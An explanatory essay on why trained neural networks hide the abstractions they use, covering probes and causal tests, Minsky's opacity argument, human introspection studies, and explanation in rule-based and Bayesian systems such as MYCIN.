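# Why neural networks are hard to inspect for the abstractions they use, and what this means for self-explanation

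## What it means to find an abstraction inside a network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic on a large set of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets those numbers. Neural networks recognise images, predict the shapes of proteins and, as large language models, produce text. On the way from input to output, a network may compute intermediate concepts, much as a person who wonders whether a shop is open first works out what day it is. A concept that a system computes from its input and then uses to reach its output is an *abstraction*. A reader of ordinary software can usually find the abstractions in its code because the programmer named them, but nobody has named the abstractions in a trained network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability (the study of networks' internal workings), Barez,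 Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Because a network's abstractions don't come with names, it is harder to check how the network reached a decision. It is also harder for the network to explain its own decisions, since citing the concept behind a decision requires some access to that concept.

### Neurons, weights and activations

The basic unit of a network is the *neuron*. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds the results, and usually applies a simple last step, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The single number it outputs is its *activation*. The list of numbers that a group of neurons produces on a given input is also called an activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before it. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with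 every input.

Training starts from random weights. It repeatedly runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is trained this way to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. The error depends only on the output, so a network that keeps a useful concept in one place scores no better than one that spreads it over a thousand neurons, provided their outputs agree.

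A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. In Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, the list is 4,096 numbers long. Every layer reads the list and adds to it in two steps, first through attention and then through a block of ordinary neurons. Attention is the only step that can move information from one token's stream to another's, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Because layers add to the list and do not write to labelled slots, the stream at any depth is a sum of contributions from everything below it.

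### One rule in three forms

Suppose there are four alarms, A, B, C and D. Each is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and the rule is to act if at least two are on. The useful abstraction is the count of alarms. As a rule list, the system is two lines long:

- c = A + B + C + D
- if c is 2 or more, act

A graphical model holds the same knowledge as a drawing, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable depends on another:

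A, B, C, D → c → act

In both forms, the count has its own place and a name, c. Anyone who wants to know why the system acted can look up c, and the system can explain its action by printing "c = 3".

Now take a small network that follows the same rule. It has two hidden neurons, so called because they lie between input and output, and to keep the arithmetic plain they skip the last step and pass on their sums unchanged:

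- h1 = 1.4A − 0.2B + 0.6C + 0.6D
- h2 = 0.2A + 1.4B + 0.8C + 0.8D

The last part of the network is an output neuron that computes 0.6h1 + 0.8h2, and the network acts if the result is above 1.5. The weights look arbitrary but follow a pattern. If d is the difference A − B, then h1 is 0.6c + 0.8d and h2 is 0.8c − 0.6d. Both h1 and h2 mix the count c with d, which is irrelevant to the rule.

When A, C and D are on and B is off, c is 3 and d is 1, so h1 is 2.6 and h2 is 1.8. Neither value equals the count, but the weighted sum 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 is 3. The same weights give the count for every input, because the d terms (0.48d and −0.48d) cancel and the c terms (0.36c and 0.64c) add up to c.

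| Alarms on | c | d | h1 | h2 | 0.6h1 + 0.8h2 | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1 | no |
| B | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | no |
| A, C | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 | yes |
| B, C | 2 | −1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2 | yes |
| A, C, D | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3 | yes |

Neither neuron alone reliably shows whether the network should act. The first neuron's activation is 1.4 when only A is on and the network should not act, but 0.4 when B and C are on and it should. The second neuron's activation is likewise higher when only B is on than when A and C are on.

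This is a *distributed representation*, in which each concept is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with a "local" scheme, which uses one unit per entity. The paper calls the local scheme easy to understand because the structure of the network matches the structure of the knowledge. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) quotes Hinton as acknowledging that units in a distributed scheme "may have no particular meaning as individuals".

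If h1 and h2 are the axes of a sheet of graph paper, each input puts the network at one point on the sheet, and the count is how far that point lies along a slanted line, the direction (0.6, 0.8). Researchers call a candidate abstraction like this a *feature*, and they usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. Turning the axes to line up with the slanted line would make the count easy to read. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through a similar case, in which the hidden values match the variables of interest only after a change of axes. The same problem arises on a larger scale in the residual stream, where, as Barez and colleagues point out, no operation singles out the individual positions in the list, so a concept can lie along any direction. Networks may also store more features than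 they have neurons, in directions that overlap slightly, which is known as superposition.

It is hard to know which way to turn the axes. Every pair of multipliers for h1 and h2 yields a number, and there are infinitely many pairs. Someone who had never thought of counting alarms would have no reason to try 0.6 and 0.8.

In a network this small, anyone can read the multipliers in the output neuron, and multiplying the layers out gives a weight of exactly 1 on each alarm. The reader still has to recognise four equal weights as a count, which is easy for a person who can count. In a large network, the nonlinear steps between layers prevent this kind of multiplying out, and the concept may be one that nobody would think of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case, in which a small language-model-style network learned to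 add numbers around a clock face. People might do this with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, that is, on waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

Counts also appear in real language models, but in a messier form than in the alarm network. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. A weighted sum of residual-stream values accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variation in that number. This linear fit is only an approximation, because the model's activations follow a curve through several dimensions as the count rises. Ten separate features each cover part of the curve.

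### Decodable, used and reportable

"The network has the concept of a count" can mean three things. The count may be *decodable* (an observer can work it out from the activations), *used* (the network's output depends on it) or *reportable* (the network can state it). In the alarm network, the count is decodable and used. The difference d is just as decodable (0.8h1 − 0.6h2 gives it exactly), but the output doesn't depend on it, so by the definition above it is not one of the network's abstractions. Neither is reportable, because the network's only output is to act or not.

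Researchers usually test decodability with a *probe*, a simple classifier or formula trained to read a chosen concept from activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version under that name. To probe the alarm network, one would run all sixteen inputs, record h1 and h2 each time, label each pair with the true count, and use a standard fitting procedure to find the best multipliers. These would be 0.6 and 0.8, which give the true count with no error. The observer chooses the concept when labeling the data, and Sharkey and colleagues note that probing can find only the concepts that researchers were already looking for.

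A probe can also do fairly well on a concept that the network does not represent separately. If we label the sixteen inputs by whether alarm D is on, a probe that answers "yes" when the count is 3 or more is right on eleven of them, compared with eight for blind guessing. Yet the hidden neurons hold nothing about D beyond its contribution to the count. More flexible probes make this problem worse because they can construct a concept from partial information. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe training a second probe on random labels and checking how much better the real one does. Even a perfect score does not show that the network uses the concept, because the probe is separate and the network does not depend on its output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, named this disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of the method.

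To find out whether the network uses a concept, researchers run a *causal test*, in which they remove or change an internal state and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. One common form copies part of the internal state from one run into another. For example, the alarm network acts when A, C and D are on. If the experimenter changes the count component in that run from 3 to 1, the value from a run with only B on, and leaves d alone, the hidden values become 1.4 and 0.2 and the network stops acting. If the experimenter instead replaces d and leaves the count alone, the hidden values become 1.0 and 3.0 and the network still acts. So the output depends on the count and not on the difference, d.

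The result of transplanting a single neuron is harder to interpret. Replacing h1 alone puts the output sum at 1.32, and the network stops acting. No set of alarms adds up to 1.32, so the edit has pushed the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Its behavior there is weak evidence about how it normally behaves, including whether h1 is the count. Negative results can also mislead, because removing one copy of the information may change nothing if the network holds a second copy elsewhere.

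Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran almost exactly this transplant on Llama-2-7B. They gave the model the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century, each followed by "was born in 19", and trained probes to read the birth year from the residual stream at the end of the name. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the data best, but replacing one person's value along its direction with another's did not change the decade the model predicted. The squared error against the decade the edit should have produced was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A second probe fitted the birth years less closely, but edits along its direction cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction the researchers had found by searching directly for causal effect.

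The researchers attribute the least-squares probe's failure to how it weights directions. If the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, the probe gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. A direction that hardly varies can therefore get a very large weight from a slight accidental correlation. The better probe used ridge regression, which limits these weights by adding a constant to the divisor. Testing on new names would have exposed the bad probe in Llama, but testing on unseen cases would not have exposed the one in a small transformer the researchers also studied. That probe predicted such cases accurately, even though its direction had almost no effect on the output. The language-model half of the study covers only one model and one attribute, and even the better probe removed less than half of the error.

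A failed probe is also poor grounds for saying that a network does not use a concept. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid. In the middle layers, a probe at the position of a shape could barely recover the total. Yet when they copied the activations at that position from an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one, the network's answer changed from one to two. In the final layers, the probe was over 90 per cent accurate, but copying the activations had no effect.

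Whether a network uses a concept can also depend on the layer and token position examined. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked language models how many identical items a string contained. In all six open models they examined internally, a linear probe could recover the count at every depth they tried. Editing the count along the probe's direction at the last token, just before the answer, left the answer essentially unchanged. Editing it across the positions of the items, midway through the layers, changed the answer in three of the six models. A claim that a model uses the count should therefore specify the layer and position.

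Reporting is trivial for the rule list and impossible for the alarm network. A language model is in between, since it produces words and could in principle state any concept it has computed. This requires a path from the internal state to the words, and a self-report counts as introspection only if it is accurate because of such a path. Researchers may be able to decode a state from the network even if no such path exists. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave small language models a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked how many there were. Llama-3.2-1B answered "8" every time, although probes recovered the right count almost perfectly from every layer after the input. Venkatesh traced the "8" to one block of neurons near the end of the network, which replaced the leading candidate answer with a fixed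 wrong one.

The probe evidence is weaker than it looks because Venkatesh trained the probes on thirteen prompts that differed only in the length of the list. The probes may therefore have picked up the position of the last token, which rises with the count. The comparison between models is still informative because the probe did better on the model that answered wrongly. At the final layer, it accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the count in Llama-3.2-3B, which answered "14", and 84 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, which answered correctly.

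## The view that knowledge spread over a network cannot be read from outside

The alarm network is small enough that a person can multiply out its weights by hand and find the count. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990; reprinted in *AI Magazine*, 1991), Marvin Minsky argued that in networks of any real size, the knowledge in the weights can't be read from outside, and that the parts of a human mind have the same trouble reading one another's knowledge. Minsky, a founder of AI research, published the essay when the field had split into two camps. The symbolic camp wrote knowledge down as rules and logical formulas, while the connectionist camp trained neural networks. Minsky thought both camps relied too heavily on a single kind of representation and wanted systems that combined several.

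### The Problem of Opacity

Minsky lists several weaknesses of networks and calls the most serious one the Problem of Opacity. He argues that what a network has learned is stored in its numerical coefficients, or weights, and is "not accessible outside that net". An engineer can copy every weight, but no other system can use what the weights encode. If the alarm system is a rule list, a second program can look up c and use it for a new purpose, such as logging how often three alarms sound together. A second program attached to the alarm network would have access only to numbers like 1.4 and 0.6, and would have to infer that they encode a count.

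Minsky thinks networks become more opaque as their representations become more distributed, because an outside system then has to reason about ingredients that have no location. An observer of a network with two hidden neurons needs the right pair of multipliers to identify a concept. When thousands of concepts share thousands of neurons, the observer needs thousands of multipliers for each concept and has no list of the concepts.

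In his book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky had proposed that a mind consists of many small specialised processes grouped into larger "agencies". He thought that each agency develops its own internal code, so no agency can follow the workings of another in detail. He suspected that brains work around this problem rather than solve it, with some agencies learning to model what others do. Such a model may draw partly on direct channels into the other agency, but he thought it comes mostly from observing what that agency does and generalising, as a scientist would.

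Minsky grants that an outside system could in principle model a network accurately by testing hypotheses about its structure. But he doubts this would be worthwhile, because a model that merely duplicated the network would add nothing. A rough model "based on concepts already available to that observer" would be simpler and more useful. Such a model can be wrong, even entirely wrong, as long as it is useful often enough. An agency that manages many others also could not handle all their details, so it has to work with summaries of what they seem to do.

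Like Minsky's observer, a researcher with a probe starts with a concept already in mind. But the researcher can record every activation and change any of them, which Minsky's agencies mostly cannot do. When Emneby and colleagues edited a birth year inside Llama-2-7B and the predicted decade changed, they had extracted some of the network's knowledge and used it. Such experiments rule out the strongest reading of Minsky's claim, that nothing inside a network can be recovered. They don't rule out a weaker reading, that observers recover only the concepts they thought to look for.

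Minsky's low opinion of human self-knowledge follows from the same view. If the parts of the brain that produce speech have only a rough model of the parts that decide, people who explain their decisions are describing that model. He writes that the insights people gain from meditation and other self-examination are genuine "only infrequently". At the end of the essay, he uses this point against critics who held that symbolic machines could never be self-aware. He says people have little consciousness or insight into their own machinery because their brains are mostly connectionist.

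### What people say about their own reasons

Minsky offers no experiments in support of this. The best-known evidence is in a psychology review published thirteen years earlier. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

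In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to steer later answers. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned the pairs when asked why they had given an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

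Nisbett and Wilson propose that such answers come from people's theories about what usually causes what. The weave of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its position on a table. People feel as if they are looking inward when they are judging plausibility. This closely resembles Minsky's agency that models another agency from outside, except that the observer and the observed belong to the same person.

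The proposal can be tested, because if people explain themselves by applying common theories, strangers who know only the situation should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had participants read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee during the interview or had been in a car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the woman on four qualities and then said how much each fact had affected each rating. The researchers could calculate the true effects by comparing participants who had read different versions. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings.

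The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Good grades are an obvious reason to think someone intelligent, so participants could have answered accurately from a good theory, without introspection. Nisbett and Wilson therefore recommend a stricter criterion for awareness, under which a report counts only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

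Nisbett and Wilson name several weaknesses in the studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. Embarrassment is a less plausible explanation for an older experiment they describe, in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and people soon thought of making a pendulum. Those who had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped, though noticing it was nothing to be embarrassed about.

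The correlations from the job-applicant study are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares group averages over only five facts, so it shows little about whether a particular participant knew what had moved a particular rating. Critics later objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the study found evidence that people did have access to some of their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that whatever access people have is too weak to produce generally reliable reports, even seconds after the event, but they did not claim that accurate introspection was impossible.

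A more important gap for Minsky's argument is that the experiments examined what people report, not how the brain stores knowledge. A mind made entirely of neat rules would give the same sort of answers if it couldn't access those rules when speaking. Nisbett and Wilson themselves attribute some failures to memory, since something can influence a judgment without ever entering short-term memory. Their evidence supports the idea that people explain themselves with rough models, but it does not show that distributed storage is the cause.

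### The same loss in logical formulas

It is easy to take Minsky for a defender of rules against networks. Yet he finds "analogous issues of opacity" in symbolic systems, and his example uses nothing but elementary logic. Take four statements, A, B, C and D, each true or false, and write AB for "A and B are both true". Minsky compares three formulas:

- A or B or C or D
- AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD
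- ABC or ABD or ACD or BCD

If the letters stand for alarms, the middle formula is the rule "act if at least two are on", written without the idea of a count. It gives the right answer for every combination of alarms, and a computer can evaluate it easily, but it is hard to see how it relates to the other two formulas. Comparing the formulas by their number of terms (four, six and four) would make the top and bottom ones the closest pair. The formulas have no terms in common, so counting shared terms would not show how they are related either.

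Minsky then introduces the notation S(n) for "n of the arguments are true". Since each formula also holds when more than n of them are true, S(n) has to mean "at least n". The formulas become S(1), S(2) and S(3), which makes it clear that they are variations on one idea. Changing the rule from "at least two alarms" to "at least three" now means changing one digit in S(2), whereas in the long version it means replacing every term.

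The long version quickly becomes unmanageable. With twenty alarms and the rule "at least ten", it needs 184,756 terms of ten letters each. Every term is clear, but a person could read them for weeks without noticing that the rule is about counting. A term such as AC describes two alarms and doesn't show the larger pattern. Minsky calls this kind of formula "locally senseless".

He argues that networks and formulas can both lose what he calls intermediate-level concepts. The elements of a network may mean nothing individually because each one carries a little of everything, while those of a long formula mean too little because each is so small. He expects this to do no harm on easy problems. He thinks progress on harder ones usually depends on finding an analogy or a variation on a theme, and a system cannot vary a theme unless it represents that theme somewhere.

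Turning a network into symbols therefore does not by itself make it understandable. A program that extracts rules from a trained network could correctly return the 184,756 terms, and someone would still have to supply or discover the idea of a count. Discovery is sometimes possible. Minsky points out that his formulas are symmetric, meaning that swapping any two letters leaves the formula true in exactly the same cases. A computer can test for this symmetry without any notion of counting, and a rule that passes for every pair of letters can depend only on how many letters are true. The four equal weights in the alarm network indicate the same kind of symmetry.

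### Knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system

Minsky describes an adult mind whose parts are already opaque to one another. In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith asked how a child gets past this opacity. They call what a network has learned "knowledge in the system" but "not yet knowledge to the system", in a passage the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes in his commentary, *Learning and Labeling* (1993). The network can act on this knowledge, but no other process can examine it or apply it elsewhere unless the system recodes it in a more explicit form, a step Karmiloff-Smith called *representational redescription*.

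Karmiloff-Smith's evidence came from children. In one task, she asked them to draw a man that does not exist. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, explains the task through an imaginary child called Paloma. Paloma learns to draw a person by putting together a head, a body, two legs and two arms. With practice, the steps fuse into a single routine that she can carry out but cannot take apart. Later, when asked for a man that does not exist, she can leave out a leg, and later still she can swap an arm with a leg. On Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's account, she can do this because she has made a second, more explicit version of the routine, in which the parts are separate.

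Their theory distinguishes knowledge that other mental processes can use from knowledge that the child can also put into words. A child may learn to rearrange a drawing before being able to explain how. Abrahamsen reads Karmiloff-Smith's data from several areas of skill as showing purely implicit knowledge at three to four years, explicit parts at about five, and conscious, reportable knowledge at six or seven.

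In this theory, redescription happens after a child has already succeeded at a task. In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) recounts one of Karmiloff-Smith's examples from French. A young child correctly says "un mouchoir" for both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief". Later the child may start saying "un de mouchoir" to mean "one handkerchief", which is wrong but marks a distinction that the earlier speech left hidden. Eventually the mistake disappears, and the child sounds the same as before but relies on a different kind of representation. Ordinary network training gives no reason to expect a similar change, because once the network's answers are right, little error remains to drive a reorganisation.

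McClelland, who helped to found the connectionist movement, heard this criticism in person at a conference in Oxford in 1987, where he presented a network that learned to predict which side of a balance would go down. Like children's predictions, the network's at first depended only on the number of weights on each side, and later also on their distance from the centre. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had dealt with the implicit part of the problem and left out the more important part, the redescription. More than thirty years later, McClelland agreed that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge.

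Clark and Karmiloff-Smith only sketched how a network might do this. They suggested copying a trained network and pruning the least relevant units from the copy, which would leave a smaller version for other uses while the original kept working. Abrahamsen liked the suggestion but also offered an explanation that needs no second version. Paloma had ideas of heads, arms and legs before she could draw, and she may have learned to use them to divide her drawing routine into parts. If so, she can separate only the parts she already has concepts for, like Minsky's observer. Abrahamsen thought it would be hard to choose between the two accounts without building both and comparing them with the data.

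Clark and Karmiloff-Smith took the human gift for language to be a product of a deeper capacity for redescription. Dennett suspected the reverse, that redescription depends on learning to talk. A small child repeats "Hot!" and "Don't touch the stove!" with little idea of what the words mean, and so forms a habit of commenting on its own activities. The words become familiar objects that the child can store, recall and compare, and eventually understand. Dennett writes that a polar bear deals expertly with snow but, without language, has no way of considering snow in general. He presents all this as speculation. If he is right, a system needs words and must also learn to attach them to its own activity. A language model has the words, but that does not show how many of its internal states it can report.

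McClelland describes an attempt to build a form of redescription into a network. His former student Andrew Lampinen used a pattern of activations to set the weights of a second network, with an intermediary network translating between the two. The pattern then served as a description of what the second network could do, and another network could transform it. Lampinen trained a network to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it, and this also worked for games it had not been trained on. But McClelland notes that Lampinen designed the redescription, whereas in Karmiloff-Smith's theory the learner produces it unprompted.

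Lampinen's pattern is still a list of numbers. Another network can use it, but a person learns no more from looking at it than from looking at the weights. Making knowledge available to the rest of a system therefore doesn't make it readable to people, though Minsky's phrase "not accessible outside that net" covers both kinds of access.

### Smolensky's answer: the exact account lies below concepts

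Minsky, Clark and Karmiloff-Smith all think a good system would have to restore the missing concepts. Two years before Minsky's essay, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that there may be no exact set of concepts to restore.

Smolensky begins by distinguishing following rules from having a skill. A beginner in physics applies the taught rules one at a time, and a program that manipulates named concepts describes this well. An expert often just sees the answer, much as a fluent speaker produces a grammatical sentence without consulting a grammar. Symbolic researchers had generally assumed that the expert runs the same sort of rules unconsciously. Smolensky proposed that skilled performance comes from a network in which the concepts the expert would use in conversation are spread over many units.

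The units interact simply, but the patterns of activation that stand for concepts interact in complicated ways that an analyst can typically work out only approximately. Smolensky concludes that a complete, formal and precise account of the system is generally possible only in terms of units, not concepts. He mentions a network that David Rumelhart and McClelland trained to put English verbs into the past tense. A person would use words like "go" and "went" to describe what it does, but the network represents "go" as a large pattern over fine details of pronunciation, such as whether the lips are rounded between one kind of sound and another.

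If Smolensky is right, a network would remain opaque even to an observer who could see everything in it. The observer would find no hidden list of rules, because the network does not follow one exactly. Any explanation in words, whether from a researcher or from the system itself, would be a simplification. It could still be a good one, judged by how well it predicts what the network does.

Smolensky's claim cannot hold for every network, which is why he needs the word "generally". The alarm network has distributed neurons but can still be described exactly in terms of a count. The language model that tracks the length of a line is a better example of his claim. A simple count fits its activations closely but misses the curve they follow, so saying that it "keeps a count" is informative but slightly wrong, as Smolensky would expect. Experiments are needed to measure how large the error usually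 is for the concepts people care about, because he gives no figure.

### Did opaque learners stop improving?

Minsky predicted that opacity would eventually hold networks back. A learner has to work out which of its parts deserve credit for a success, and it has to come up with a new idea to try after a failure. He argued that both are hard if the learner's existing ideas are not separate things that it can pick out and revise. He concluded that distributed learning "ultimately limits growth". Unless a distributed system could "crystallize its knowledge into lucid representations", its learning would slow down, and it would be unable to solve problems beyond some degree of complexity.

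This worry was reasonable in 1990. Minsky complained that most publications showed networks succeeding on small examples and did not address how the results would scale. He did not say at what size problems would begin, and he accepted that the limit might be high enough for practical purposes.

By late 2026, neural networks had solved famous open problems in mathematics that demand long chains of reasoning and unexpected analogies. These networks store their knowledge in distributed weights that nobody can read like a list of rules, so Minsky's prediction that such learners would be unable to manage this kind of thinking has failed.

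The weak point in Minsky's argument was probably his assumption that a learner needs recognisable parts in order to credit the right ones. The standard training procedure assigns credit to individual weights, without requiring any part of the network to have a name or a meaning. Researchers already used this method in 1990, but they could not yet know how well it would work with vastly more data and computing power.

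A concept can also be distributed without being vague. The count in the alarm network has no neuron of its own, but the output neuron recovers it exactly with two multipliers. Later layers can build on such a concept as easily as if it had its own neuron. Even if a person cannot find the parts, the system may still have parts to work with, so Minsky's conclusion that it has none does not follow.

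The failure matters for self-explanation because, if Minsky had been right, a network would have had to make its concepts explicit before it could solve very hard problems, and its explanations could have drawn on those concepts. But networks can become highly capable while their weights stay unreadable, so greater ability won't necessarily bring readable concepts, and solving a hard problem is no evidence that a system can state how it did so. This does not affect Minsky's claim about access.

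A defender of Minsky could point to the word "unless" and reply that successful networks must have crystallised their knowledge after all. The orderly method that the clock-face network learned for addition is some evidence for this. But researchers understood that method only in retrospect, so this kind of crystallising does not make a network transparent. And if every success counts as proof that knowledge has crystallised, no success could count against the prediction. The defender therefore needs a way to measure how localised a network's concepts are that does not depend on how well the network performs.

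A better defence is that today's models differ from the machines Minsky had in mind. He was writing about homogeneous networks, with the same simple structure throughout and hardly any short-term memory. He argued that such a network cannot handle a task nested inside a similar task, because the inner task overwrites the unfinished work on the outer one, and that it cannot explore one option, return to the starting point and try another. He said that enough temporary memory would fix this. A language model has such memory, because any intermediate result it writes out becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. Attention also gives it access to activations from earlier positions. A model that works through a proof in writing uses words to hold separate, reusable pieces of the problem, which looks a good deal like the combination of network and symbols that Minsky recommended.

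This defence succeeds only if the written steps are what lifts the limit. Its supporters would need to show that models answering without written steps reach a ceiling that larger size and more training do not raise. A lower score for those models would not be enough, because each word a model writes also gives it another round of computation. Researchers could control for this by replacing the steps with the same amount of meaningless filler. If the model still solved the problem, it would not have needed the concepts in the text. Researchers could also change an intermediate result in the text and check whether the final answer changed to match, which is a causal test on words instead of activations.

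Minsky's prediction was about how models learn, so even a clear result on those tests of how they solve problems would not settle it. To defend the prediction, supporters would have to compare models trained with written steps to similar models trained only on final answers, and find that the models trained only on answers stop improving.

They would also have to account for what happens between one written step and the next, where a language model's weights determine which idea is worth trying. Minsky was content for opaque networks to do small jobs, and he thought most of the agents in a mind do jobs so small that each agent would look like a toy. The defence therefore works only if each step is a small job too. That is far from obvious in research mathematics, where choosing the next step can be most of the difficulty.

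## The view that abstractions should be built in: rules, graphs and labelled concepts

Someone who has to check a decision may prefer a system whose concepts are built in explicitly, even though opaque networks can do difficult work. For example, the rule list for the four alarms can report its count accurately because the same symbol appears in both its reasoning and its explanation. Researchers have built much larger systems on this principle since the 1970s, first with rules and graphs and more recently inside neural networks.

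### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It held specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. One rule identified an organism as Neisseria, with a strength of 0.8, if it was round and gram-negative (the result of a staining test). MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it found the rules that could settle the identity, looked for the facts those rules needed, and prompted the doctor for any it could not work out.

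*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts a doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. The organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection began outside hospital, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the goal one level above, which is to use the family to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to move down a level and see how MYCIN established a fact. For the organism's oxygen needs, MYCIN cites rule 27, and for the stain, it prints "You said so" with the number of the question the doctor answered.

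MYCIN took these answers from a record called the history tree. Each node recorded a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. The rules used only 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into a sentence.

This counts as introspection in the sense defined earlier. Unlike the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, MYCIN gave the rule it was actually running. But the explanation routines did not read the code of the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that decided which rule to try next. Programmers had written their own understanding of the interpreter into the routines, so a later change to the interpreter could have made some explanations false.

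### Following evidence through a graph

The numbers attached to MYCIN's rules were less sound than its explanations. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) reports that MYCIN's way of combining these numbers was inconsistent and could lead to wrong results. Bayesian networks avoid this by using ordinary probability theory. A Bayesian network is a graph like the one drawn for the alarms, but each variable also has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Once a user enters some findings, the program computes the probabilities for all the other variables.

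*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) shows how to trace a conclusion through such a graph. The example is ASIA, a small network about lung disease. An abnormal X-ray is evidence for the node "tuberculosis or lung cancer". If the patient does not have tuberculosis, that evidence supports lung cancer. Sevilla's program describes each step in a sentence and labels the inference as strong, moderate or weak.

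To score a step, the program multiplies the incoming evidence by the relevant probability table and sums over the variables that are not of interest. It then divides by what the table would have given without the evidence, which leaves only the effect of the new information. For the X-ray argument, the result is 0.9515 to 0.0485 in favour of cancer, so someone who started from even odds would end up about 95 per cent sure that the patient has cancer. The strength of the argument is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 2.98, and the program presents the strongest arguments first.

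A Bayesian network is harder to explain than a set of rules. Lacave and Díez attribute this to its method of calculation, which follows the laws of probability and does not imitate human reasoning. Inference can also go in the opposite direction to the arrows. Smoking causes bronchitis in the ASIA graph, so a patient's bronchitis is evidence of smoking, which in turn is weak evidence of lung cancer. Arguments can interact too, so that two arguments have a different effect together than separately. Sevilla presents arguments separately only if treating them separately changes the result by less than a chosen amount.

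The explanation is therefore a simplification, but the program can measure its error by comparing it with the full calculation over the same named variables. Nobody can make that comparison for a person's account of why they liked a stocking. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, tested the approach on medical examples, and participants found it significantly more useful than an existing method for understanding the network's reasoning.

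### What a trace leaves out

A system can report exactly which rule it used but be unable to explain why the rule is a good one. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes this problem in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that calculated doses of the heart drug digitalis. One of the medical students and fellows who tried the program asked why it recommended reducing a dose temporarily. The program could describe its steps, such as setting a reduction factor to 0.75 when the patient's calcium was high, but it contained no information about why high calcium mattered. The programmers had needed that knowledge only while writing the code. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

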